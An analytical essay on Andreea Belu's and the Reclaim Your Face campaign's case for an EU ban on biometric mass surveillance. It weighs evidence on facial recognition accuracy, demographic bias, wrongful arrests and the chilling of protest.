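# Andreea Belu's case against biometric mass surveillance

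## Andreea Belu, the Reclaim Your Face campaign and their argument

Andreea Belu is a campaigner at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of some 45 civil society organisations that works on privacy, surveillance and free expression in the European Union. Since late 2020 EDRi has led Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that wants the EU to outlaw "biometric mass surveillance", by which it means processing biometric data in public spaces indiscriminately or with arbitrary targeting. Biometric data are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice or gait, that can identify them. Belu argues that biometric mass surveillance discriminates against people whom societies already mistreat and frightens others away from protest, and that the EU should ban it outright.

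### Belu's work and the texts she signed

According to EDRi's *Our Team*, Belu is the network's Head of Campaigns and Communications and develops the strategy for its public campaigns. She has a master's degree in business administration and philosophy from Copenhagen Business School. She also co-founded the Danish privacy organisation OptIn4Privacy and worked for a privacy start-up and the think tank DataEthics.eu, according to re:publica's *Andreea Belu*, a 2019 conference biography. She has spoken for EDRi at the Chaos Communication Congress, the yearly gathering of a German hacker association, where her session was titled "Citizens or subjects? The battle to control our bodies, speech and communications", according to Chaos Computer Club's *Andreea Belu*.

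Belu's job is to communicate EDRi's positions to the public, and colleagues wrote most of the policy texts. In September 2021 EDRi's *Our Team* listed Ella Jakubowska as leading advocacy on biometric mass surveillance, and gave Belu's life goal as making EDRi's work "chewable & digestible for the wide public". Two texts from that year carry Belu's name. *The dangers of Biometric Mass Surveillance #ReclaimYourFace*, an article published under her name alone in the magazine shado, is the fullest statement of her views and sets out both the historical case and the call for a ban. *Can a COVID-19 face mask protect you from facial recognition technology too?*, which she signed with Harmit Kambo of the charity Privacy International, describes an attempt to design a face mask that would defeat facial recognition, and also ends with a call for a ban. She discussed the difficulty of defeating facial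 recognition, and the campaign's petition, as a guest on Privacy International's podcast *Evading facial recognition*.

The shado article has no printed date, but its contents date it fairly closely. Belu mentions a "recent" Hungarian law against LGBTQ people and treats the June 2021 support of the EU's two main data protection bodies as fresh news. She joined the magazine's site on 5 August 2021, according to shado's *Andreea Belu*.

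EDRi's *Mass facial recognition is the apparatus of police states* (2021), a repost of a February 2021 Euronews op-ed, often sounds sharper than the campaign's other texts. It credits Jakubowska alone, so its warnings about a "thought-police" are hers rather than Belu's. EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021), a press release from the same day, calls a ban "our only hope" against the identification and judgment of people by face, body and behaviour. Belu may have worked on it, given her post, but it is credited only to EDRi.

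By 2024 she had turned to technology and the climate. As a fellow of the Green Web Foundation, she set out to map "techno-solutionist" narratives about the climate emergency, which present technology as the answer to problems with political causes (Green Web Foundation, *Andreea Belu*). With Becky Kazansky of the University of Amsterdam, she wrote EDRi's *EU’s twin transition in crisis*, which criticises the EU's pairing of digital and green policy. They argued that politicians were increasingly diverting money meant for the climate and digital transitions to the arms industry.

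### How the technology works

In *Facial Recognition*, a paper for the Council of Europe, Azria and Wickert (2019) place the technology within computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. A typical system first detects which part of an image contains a face, without identifying the person. A neural network then converts that part into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. Finally, the software calculates a similarity score between the new template and each stored one.

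The system treats a score as a match only if it is above a threshold that the operator chooses. With a lower threshold, the police find more of the people they want but also get more false alerts, in which the system matches the wrong person. Raising the threshold reduces both. Better software makes this trade-off less severe, but no setting removes it.

Unlocking a phone requires a single comparison, between the face in front of the camera and the face its owner enrolled. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Searching a crowd is identification, or one-to-many matching, in which the software compares every passer-by with everyone on a list. If 5,000 people walk past a camera and the list holds 1,000 names, the system makes five million comparisons, and each could produce a false alert. An error rate too low for a phone's owner to notice can therefore produce enough false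 alerts at a railway station to keep officers busy all day.

EDRi's own reason for separating the two has less to do with errors than with how data is collected and used. According to its short legal explainer, *Biometric Mass Surveillance*, operators of untargeted recognition in public collect or process sensitive data indiscriminately or with arbitrary targeting, on a large scale, and without the knowledge or control of the people passing by. The phone's owner, by contrast, knows what is happening and has chosen it. *Biometric & Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States* (2021), a report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that authentication does not currently pose a risk of biometric mass surveillance, though a change in the law could increase that risk.

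Under this definition, EDRi counts a police search of a crowd for people on a watchlist as mass surveillance, because the cameras must capture and the software must analyse everyone's face, even if the system immediately discards those that don't match. EDRi applies the term to cameras that Belgian police ran at Brussels airport in 2019, which checked all visitors against a watchlist. Police can describe such a search as targeted, since they are looking only for the people on the list. Much of the later disagreement about safeguards comes from this difference over whom a watchlist search affects.

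The campaign also uses the term "biometric mass surveillance" for software that does not identify anyone. Jakubowska, in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), calls it an umbrella term for different methods. Biometric categorisation uses a person's face or body to assign them to a group, such as a gender or an ethnicity. Belu's example is advertising that offers men pizza and women salad. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions. Neither method needs a database of known people, and both produce a label instead of a name.

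When software identifies a passer-by as a wanted man, an officer can check the match by asking for papers, but when it labels him "aggressive", nobody can look up the correct answer. Developers usually train and test such labelling software against other people's opinions of what a face expresses, and a person's expression may have little to do with what they feel or plan.

### The argument of the shado article

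Belu wrote for a general readership and did not lay her case out formally. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. People in power have long used bodies to sort and persecute others. Belu cites racial oppression in the United States, South Africa and other settler colonies. She also cites the Nazi use of nose and head size to select victims, and the exclusion of disabled people, women and people who do not conform to gender norms.
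2. Present-day systems revive physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from outward appearance, and phrenology, its nineteenth-century relative that used the shape of the skull. Governments and companies nevertheless present the results as unbiased and objective.
3. The harm falls hardest on groups that are already marginalised. Software that guesses gender misgenders trans people. Researchers have claimed that a face can reveal sexual orientation, and a government that persecutes gay people could put such a tool to use. Anti-racism groups link new technology to over-policing.
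4. Surveillance deters protest. Belu mentions people whom Moscow police picked up for questioning after cameras had singled them out over political rallies, and speaks of "chilling effects", in which people give up lawful speech or assembly for fear of being watched.
5. Therefore governments must ban biometric mass surveillance.

Regimes that wanted to persecute people did find ways of classifying them by their bodies, but this history does not by itself show that a transport authority counting faces in a station is heading towards persecution. The history is more persuasive as a warning about who may inherit a system. Belu uses it this way when she asks what authoritarian regimes could do with software that claims to detect sexual orientation, and when she worries that surveillance introduced for the pandemic will outlast it. On this reading, the present operator's good intentions are no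 defence, because the cameras and databases will still be there under the next government. This claim about institutions needs evidence of how often systems spread to new purposes.

The comparison with physiognomy fits some of the technology. Anyone who sells software to infer sexual orientation or dangerousness from a face has to assume that appearance reveals inner character, much as physiognomists did. Identification does not require that assumption, because a match between two templates means only that two images probably show the same person. The comparison is therefore an argument against categorisation and emotion recognition, but not against searching for named suspects, the use that police forces most want to keep. To oppose that use, Belu has to rely on the technology's unequal errors and its deterrence of protest.

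At one point Belu conflates facial recognition with software that judges emotion. She writes that facial recognition "has been proven to judge Black faces to be angrier" than white ones, that many police departments have adopted it, and that wrongful arrests of people of colour have followed "due to this". But software that scores a face for anger does not identify the person. When police arrest the wrong person after a face search, the cause is a false match. Jakubowska was more careful in the February op-ed, where EDRi attributes the finding about anger to "facial analysis algorithms". The distinction matters because the two failures need separate evidence and separate remedies.

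There is also a tension between Belu's complaint that the systems misjudge people and her complaint that they deter protest. Developers could in principle answer part of the first by building more accurate software, but this would make the second worse, because a camera that reliably recognises demonstrators is a greater threat to them than one that does not. The two complaints are compatible, since different products cause the different harms and a protester can fear both a correct match and a false one. But no test of accuracy, whatever its result, could settle her whole case.

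The largest gap in Belu's argument is the step from harm to a ban. Cars and medicines also harm people, but governments mostly regulate them rather than ban them. Belu therefore also needs to claim that no narrower rule would be enough. Her article makes only part of this case, when she objects to the exceptions in the European Commission's draft AI law. The campaign supplied the rest elsewhere. EDRi's *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), the position paper behind the campaign, contends that existing law and enforcement had failed to stop EU member states from deploying unlawful systems. The legal text of the campaign's petition, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, adds that such uses are "inherently" unnecessary and disproportionate.

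The claim that safeguards have failed and the claim that biometric mass surveillance is inherently disproportionate are separate grounds for a ban. A government could answer the first by promising better enforcement, and the record of actual deployments would show whether that promise is believable. Even perfect enforcement would not answer the second. But the second claim depends on how much one values anonymity in public compared with solving crimes that surveillance might help to solve, and someone who weighs the two differently will not find it compelling.

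### The campaign and its petition

Twelve organisations from the EDRi network launched Reclaim Your Face on 12 November 2020, and more than 10,000 people added their names within two weeks, according to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020). Margrethe Vestager, the European Commissioner responsible for digital policy, immediately objected that further rules on biometrics were unnecessary because EU data protection law already generally prohibited processing biometric data. EDRi replied in its *ECI* that governments and companies were exploiting a legal grey area that only a specific law would close.

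To press for a ban, the coalition used the European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition through which EU citizens can ask the Commission to propose a law. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021, and the organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February. Its official representatives were Diego Naranjo, then EDRi's head of policy, and Riccardo Coluccini; Belu was not one of them. The organisers needed one million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. If they had succeeded, the Commission would have had to meet them and publish a formal reply, but not to propose the ban. Because of the pandemic, the Commission extended the original twelve-month collection period to 1 August 2022.

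The initiative fell far short of its signature target. Belu's article reports more than 50,000 signatures by mid-2021, and Reclaim Your Face reported 71,000 in May 2022. Its *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), published on the closing day, reports "almost 80 thousand", with almost 30,000 of them from Germany. Pressenza (2024) puts the final count at 78,092, a little under eight per cent of the target.

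The organisers refused on principle to use targeted advertising on social media, although by their account all six initiatives that had then reached a million signatures relied on it. The rules also barred residents without EU citizenship from signing, including migrants, whom the campaign counts among the people most exposed to surveillance. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?* calls this exclusion unfair. These are reasonable explanations for the low count, but they don't show that a million people would otherwise have signed.

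National authorities never verified the signatures, because they would have done so only after the organisers submitted them. Reclaim Your Face's *Privacy Policy* explains that the initiative missed its threshold, so the organisers sent no data to the Commission and later deleted everything. Both 71,000 and 78,092 are therefore counts of collected, unverified signatures.

In June 2023 Jakubowska wrote, in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society*, that "quarter of a million people" had supported the campaign's demand. A few months earlier, the campaign had written of "close to 100 thousand" citizens and residents in Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*. Jakubowska gave no breakdown of the new total. It may include people who backed the campaign without signing the official citizens' initiative,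 as the first 10,000 supporters did by adding their names before it existed. Homo Digitalis, a Greek member of the coalition, later wrote that more than 250,000 people had "signed our petition", which is wrong if the petition means the citizens' initiative.

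## Tests of accuracy and bias

### Software that judges emotion, gender and sexuality

Belu's statement that software rates Black faces as angrier most likely comes from Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, which score faces for emotions such as happiness, anger and contempt. She reported in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

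Rhue also compared players with similar smiles, in case Black and white players had posed differently. Face++ still rated the Black players angrier. Microsoft's service rated them more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. In one pair of smiling players, Face++ scored Darren Collison, who is Black, almost as high for anger as for happiness, and far higher for anger than Gordon Hayward, who is white.

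This is good evidence that two products treated Black and white faces differently, but it does not show what any player felt. Rhue's results support Belu's remark about anger. They are not evidence about the wrongful arrests, because Rhue did not test police software or study arrests.

Software that guesses gender has also been less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. People often cite this study as evidence about facial recognition, although the software classified gender and did not identify anyone. Better training data can narrow such a gap, but software that can only answer "male" or "female" will still misclassify non-binary people, which is closer to Belu's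 complaint about misgendering.

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the best-known study of whether software can detect sexual orientation from faces. Given two photographs from a dating site, one of a gay man and one of a straight man, their software picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For women the figure was 71 per cent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied that the software could have relied on glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle, which reflect how people present themselves rather than the shape of their faces. Choosing between two photographs is also much easier than searching a crowd. Most people in a crowd are straight, so most of the people the software labelled gay would be straight too. A government could still persecute people because of the label, so Belu's fear of misuse does not depend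 on the software being accurate.

### Unequal errors in identification

The study usually cited on identification is from 2019, when the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. According to ID Tech, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched in one-to-many searches, and some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The factor of 100 is an extreme from one-to-one comparisons, and many algorithms did much better.

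The Security Industry Association, a trade body with an obvious interest in the matter, stresses the other end of the range. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points to six suppliers of identification software for which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups. The two accounts are compatible because the products varied so much. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* noted that NIST itself warned against general statements about all algorithms. Belu's description of the technology as racist was thus true of many products when she wrote, but finding out whether it is true of a given police system requires testing that system at the threshold the police use.

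### From error rates to false alerts

Suppose that 90,000 people walk through a station in a day, that ten of them are on a police watchlist, and that the software recognises 80 per cent of the people on the list. It will find eight of the ten. If it also raises a false alert for 0.1 per cent of everyone else, officers will get about 90 false alerts and eight correct ones, so more than nine in ten alerts will be false. With a false-alert rate of 0.001 per cent, they will get eight correct alerts and about one false one.

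Police and their critics have sometimes quoted different measures of accuracy from the same results. In Eurozine's *The end of anonymity* (2020), Daniel Leisegang reports the London police's claim that their cameras falsely identified only one person in a thousand. He treats the claim as refuted by Pete Fussey, a surveillance researcher who evaluated the trials for the police and found only 19 per cent of matches correct. Both figures can be right, because the police counted errors among everyone who walked past, while Fussey counted correct matches among the alerts.

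Leisegang makes a more serious mistake about Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the German authorities began a year-long trial of three systems in 2017. According to the official results, the systems recognised 80 per cent of the volunteers. Critics calculated that even the best single system averaged only 68.5 per cent. Leisegang concludes from the official figure that the cameras falsely identified 18,000 of the station's 90,000 daily passengers, but the remaining 20 per cent were volunteers whom the software failed to recognise, not strangers whom it mistook for someone else.

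Germany's interior ministry put the false-alert rate below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 90 false alerts a day for 90,000 passengers. The figure of 18,000 is therefore at least 200 times too high. Even 90 a day would have been a serious problem, though, for a system meant to find a few suspects.

London's police now get far fewer false alerts than this. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* lists 17 confirmed false alerts between 6 January and 16 October, among roughly 4.65 million faces. That rate, about 0.0004 per cent, would produce one false alert every three days at the imaginary station. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

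Some of the improvement comes from better software, and some from a stricter threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use. Computer Weekly reported that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The Met now sets the threshold at 0.64 and usually searches for 17,000 to 19,000 people. At the laboratory's rate, a list of 18,000 would have produced about 1,400 false alerts among the faces scanned in 2026, rather than the actual 17. Street conditions differ from a test, but the higher threshold probably explains much of the gap. Nobody knows how many more wanted people the software misses as a result, because those who walk past without an alert are not recorded.

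A facial recognition system can have a very low false-alert rate and still produce no useful alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The software's false-alert rate was about as low as the Met's, but it found nobody on the watchlist.

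### Who receives the false alerts

The Met's 2026 record does not give the ethnicity of the people misidentified in the 17 false alerts. The latest breakdown, in its autumn 2025 annual report, covers ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

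The chance that at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve Black people depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the passers-by were Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance would be about 5 per cent. If 40 per cent were Black, it would be about 1 per cent. Black people make up about 13.5 per cent of London's population, though the police often place cameras in areas where the share is higher. A watchlist with many Black faces would also give a Black passer-by more chances of resembling someone on it. The Met's explanation is possible, but ten cases are too few to show that the system treats everyone equally, and the imbalance is large enough that the force should publish the ethnicity figures for 2026.

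Laboratory tests do not fully settle the question either. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found equal performance between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but significantly more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. Fussey disputes the Met's claim that the test proves its system is unbiased. A strict threshold produces few false matches, so a test can miss a real difference between groups. It also means that few people are harmed by any such difference, which matters more to the people being scanned.

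Results for other live systems are mixed. The laboratory found no significant demographic differences in Corsight's Apollo 4 at two thresholds, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. But Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

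### Searches after the event and wrongful arrests

The evidence of bias is much stronger for searches that British police make after a crime. They compare an image from a source such as a security camera or a phone with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software they used. If the person was in the database, it found them in more than 99 per cent of searches.

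At a lower threshold, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, which was still ten times the rate for white people.

These results support Belu's charge of racism and sexism better than anything she cited. But Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software dated from 2020 and that NIST has recorded improvements in Cognitec's later versions. The Home Office has bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. A government can therefore reduce this bias considerably without banning the technology.

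Police have to be willing to use a fairer setting, however. Forces had earlier lobbied successfully against one because it gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The bias the laboratory measured therefore resulted partly from the choice of threshold.

The Home Office also relies on people to catch the software's errors. A trained operator and an investigator must each check a match, and the police must find other evidence before they act. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know this and that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a few cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Some users had also uploaded blurred images or images with several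 faces. A visual check is a weak safeguard because the software picks out strangers who look like the suspect, and the same resemblance may fool an officer.

Such searches have led to arrests of innocent people. When Belu wrote in 2021, the American press had reported three such cases, all involving Black men. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases in the United States, mostly involving people who were not white, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police also wrongly jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months. In Britain, POST, Parliament's science and technology office, links the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026 to a retrospective search. The American count is probably too low, since suspects do not always learn that police used facial recognition.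 Nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many searches American police made.

By contrast, the Met reported no arrests from its ten false alerts in 2024–25. Officers spoke briefly to six of the people and did not stop the other four, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. An officer on the street can compare the person with the photograph and ask for a name, whereas an investigator working from a database match may build a case around the wrong person before meeting them.

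Live systems can still do harm when used carelessly. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators found more false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

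### The mask that Belu and Kambo could not test

Belu's project with Harmit Kambo began with the worry that facial recognition works too well. They wanted to know whether pandemic masks could also protect people's anonymity, and asked for help from Adam Harvey and Tijmen Schep, two technologists who had experience confusing such software.

They first considered a black-and-white geometric pattern that would stop the software from detecting a face, but soon decided that face detection had become too good for this. They then considered warped, face-like features in natural and unnatural colours. The software would still detect a face, but the pattern might mislead it or lower the similarity score. A mask has little room for such a pattern, and a pattern that fooled one system might not fool another. Belu and Kambo quote "Adam", presumably Harvey, as saying that a mask can block a particular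 model trained on a particular set of images, but not facial recognition in general.

To find out whether the pattern on their mask worked, Belu and Kambo would have had to test it on a vast range of systems. Most of these were closed to outsiders, and developers kept updating them, so the two concluded that they could not know whether the mask was fully effective, partly effective or useless. They produced it anyway as a symbol of resistance, and Privacy International offered it to supporters who donated £20, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics work too well with face masks for criminals to hide*.

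They also wrote that an ordinary mask does not help a person evade facial recognition, which was too sweeping. In July 2020 NIST tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. The algorithms' error rates ranged from 5 to 50 per cent, according to EPIC's *NIST Study Finds Masks Undermine Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020). Developers then improved how their software handled masks. Israeli researchers later made patterned masks that fooled some systems, which fits Harvey's point about particular models.

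Belu and Kambo argued that people should not have to hide their faces to stay anonymous, and that governments should ban mass facial recognition instead. Their experiment supports the premise that individuals cannot rely on protecting themselves. It supports a ban less strongly, since a government could instead limit where the police may use cameras or make them disclose which software they run.

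Facial recognition can be both too inaccurate and too hard to evade, because a system with a low threshold may recognise a woman behind a mask and also mistake a stranger for her. Better software weakens the complaint about accuracy but not the one about evasion. London's recent figures have weakened the complaint about accuracy, at least for live cameras.

### Unequal treatment without errors

Facial recognition can also discriminate when every match is correct, depending on whose faces the police store and where they put the cameras. More than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), which presents research by a Green politician. The Met says it sends cameras to crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. If so, residents of those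 areas may also benefit most from the arrests. But South West Londoner found that the arrests did not match the distribution of offences across the city, so crime alone may not explain where the cameras go.

According to Reclaim Your Face, one database available for facial recognition in the Netherlands includes 7 million people simply because they are foreign. Suppose a camera films two bystanders near a crime, a foreign resident and a Dutch citizen, neither of whom has ever been in trouble with the police. A search of that database could identify the foreigner but not the citizen. More accurate software would only make the foreigner easier to identify, because the citizen is not in the database.

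The campaign also reports that the Dutch criminal database wrongly includes 180,000 people. This is a record-keeping error, and even perfect software would match those people to records that should not exist. In 2026, British inspectors similarly found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting the wrongful records would solve this problem, but the database of foreigners would treat people unequally even if every entry were correct.

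## Evidence that surveillance deters protest

In the shado article, Belu writes that surveillance has "intimidated and silenced" human rights defenders, and that facial recognition creates chilling effects among people who would otherwise organise for social change. She adds that it risks "societies of suspicion", in which the authorities treat everyone as a potential criminal. No study can directly measure such suspicion. Intimidation and deterrence are easier to investigate, but they need different evidence. Court files can show that the police identified a demonstrator and punished her. Self-censorship leaves no such record, because a person's absence from a protest doesn't show whether she stayed at home for fear of the cameras or for some other reason.

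### Demonstrators whom the police identified

Belu's main example is about demonstrators in Moscow, none of whom she names. Two years after her article, the European Court of Human Rights decided a well-documented case of this kind, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The images did not include his name, but the police identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at an underground station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that the facial recognition cameras there had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration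 with a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, and the government neither confirmed nor denied that they had used it in Glukhin's case. The judges inferred that they had from the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's reliance on a decree that provided for such cameras in the underground. They ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and to private life. They called the technology "highly intrusive" and said that its live use requires the highest level of justification. They also said that using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect" on expression and assembly.

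The judges described what such arrests might do, but did not count people who had given up protesting. They also declined to decide whether police use of facial recognition is justified in general, and accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Gabrielli (2025), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, notes that critics have faulted the judgment for its limited ambition. The judgment strongly supports Belu's objection to using the technology against peaceful demonstrators, but it does not endorse a ban on every use.

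Glukhin's conviction would have violated his freedom of expression even if an officer had recognised him by eye. The violation came partly from a law that punished him for carrying a piece of cardboard, but facial recognition made that law much easier to enforce. It also let the police act long after a protest. According to a report quoted in the judgment, they charged some Russian protesters more than six months later, so people who had attended could not know for months whether they would be charged.

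Authorities in democracies have also identified demonstrators in this way. Dutch military police photographed Extinction Rebellion protesters at Schiphol airport in November 2022 and used facial recognition to compare the pictures with public sources such as social media profiles, according to ECNL's *Call for input for the HRC62 thematic report*, a submission to the United Nations by a European legal organisation. In July 2023, prosecutors wrote to 176 people, telling them they had been identified and would be charged next time. The authorities also misidentified seven people. The prosecutors charged none of the 176, but they plainly meant the letters to deter them from joining another climate protest.

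Belu also writes that American police used the technology against people protesting against racism. In *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*, Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi give the example of Dwreck Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser in New York. After facial recognition identified him, police harassed him at his flat for four hours without a warrant. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* collects further cases from the United States, India, Hong Kong and Chile. In some, the police accused the person of violence or reckless driving, not of protesting. Those cases show that police use facial recognition at demonstrations, but not that they use it to punish people for attending.

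### The Budapest Pride march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to ban assemblies for breaching the country's child protection rules, which in practice meant Pride marches. Police could previously use facial recognition only for offences that carried a custodial sentence. The law extended its use to every petty offence, including attending a banned assembly, as ECNL explains. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*. In Michigan Public's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025), Ádám Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union warned of a chilling effect on people "scared to go out and show their political or ideological beliefs".

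The police banned that year's Budapest Pride, but a record crowd marched anyway. ECNL puts the crowd at 100,000 or more, and DW (2026) gives an estimate of 200,000. The organisers' figure is 350,000 to 400,000, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). Observers documented cameras at the march, but ECNL knew of no reports that the police had identified or fined anyone for taking part. ECNL attributes the turnout mainly to international attention and the presence of journalists and EU politicians. Anger at Viktor Orbán's government is at least as plausible an explanation, because the march became one of the largest protests against him since he took office in 2010 (Dallas Voice, 2026).

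The Budapest march drew a large crowd despite the threat of facial recognition, but the threat may still have kept some people away. A crowd count shows only the net effect. Suppose 40,000 people would have marched in an ordinary year, the law frightened off 10,000 of them, and outrage at the law brought in 100,000 others. The crowd would number 130,000, and nobody would notice the missing 10,000. They might well be the people with the most to lose, such as a teacher who has not told her employer that she is gay.

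The size of the crowd also protected the people in it. Fining 100,000 marchers would have been a huge task, and the foreign press was watching. Fifty people demonstrating in a provincial town would have neither protection, so the turnout in Budapest is weak evidence of whether the law would deter them.

Hungary has since changed its government and part of the law. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that measures stemming from the 2021 child protection law had grossly violated the Union's common values, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zmenil zákon kritizovaný pre obmedzenia LGBTI* (2026). Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister that spring, and in June the police allowed Pride to go ahead, although the law behind the previous year's ban was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Népszava he suspected the police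 allowed it because the government had changed.

On 13 October Hungary's parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the child protection law, as reported in Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection* (2026). This weakens the case for banning a future Pride march, but it does not by itself repeal the power to use facial recognition for petty offences, which was never limited to LGBTQ events. A month before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) described the government's work as unfinished.

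### People who stay away

Researchers can look for self-censorship by asking people whether cameras would keep them away from a march. But an answer doesn't commit anyone to anything, and someone who says she would stay away might still turn out for a cause she cares about. Researchers also can't easily use a survey to distinguish lawful protesters from people avoiding arrest, whom the police are glad to deter.

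For a 2026 study of the chilling effects of surveillance, Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, worked with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who had together evaluated the London police's early trials. They gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Some had censored themselves, avoided particular assemblies or stopped associating with certain people. Others carried on but used encrypted messages or softened their language. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes groups that removed critical vocabulary from their publications and presented human rights work as neutral "aid".

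Counting demonstrators would miss most of these changes. In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, Romero (2026) adds that organisations have diverted money from their main work to digital security, and that friends and donors may avoid people under surveillance. This broadens Belu's claim about organising, since a movement can also weaken between protests.

Everyone who gave testimony for the study had already been a target of digital surveillance, so it can show how targets respond, but not how common that response is among the public. It also leaves out people who avoided activism altogether and so never became targets. The researchers treat facial recognition, spyware and the infiltration of online groups as parts of one "ecosystem" because activists experience them together. This approach may be realistic, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the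 harm comes from facial recognition, or how much a ban on it alone would undo.

Records of behaviour avoid relying on what people say. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney calls the results "clear and compelling evidence" of a chilling effect. Readers changed their behaviour although the authorities had not punished them for reading, which is the kind of self-censorship Belu has in mind. But reading an encyclopedia at home is very different from joining a march, and page views cannot show why any one reader stayed away.

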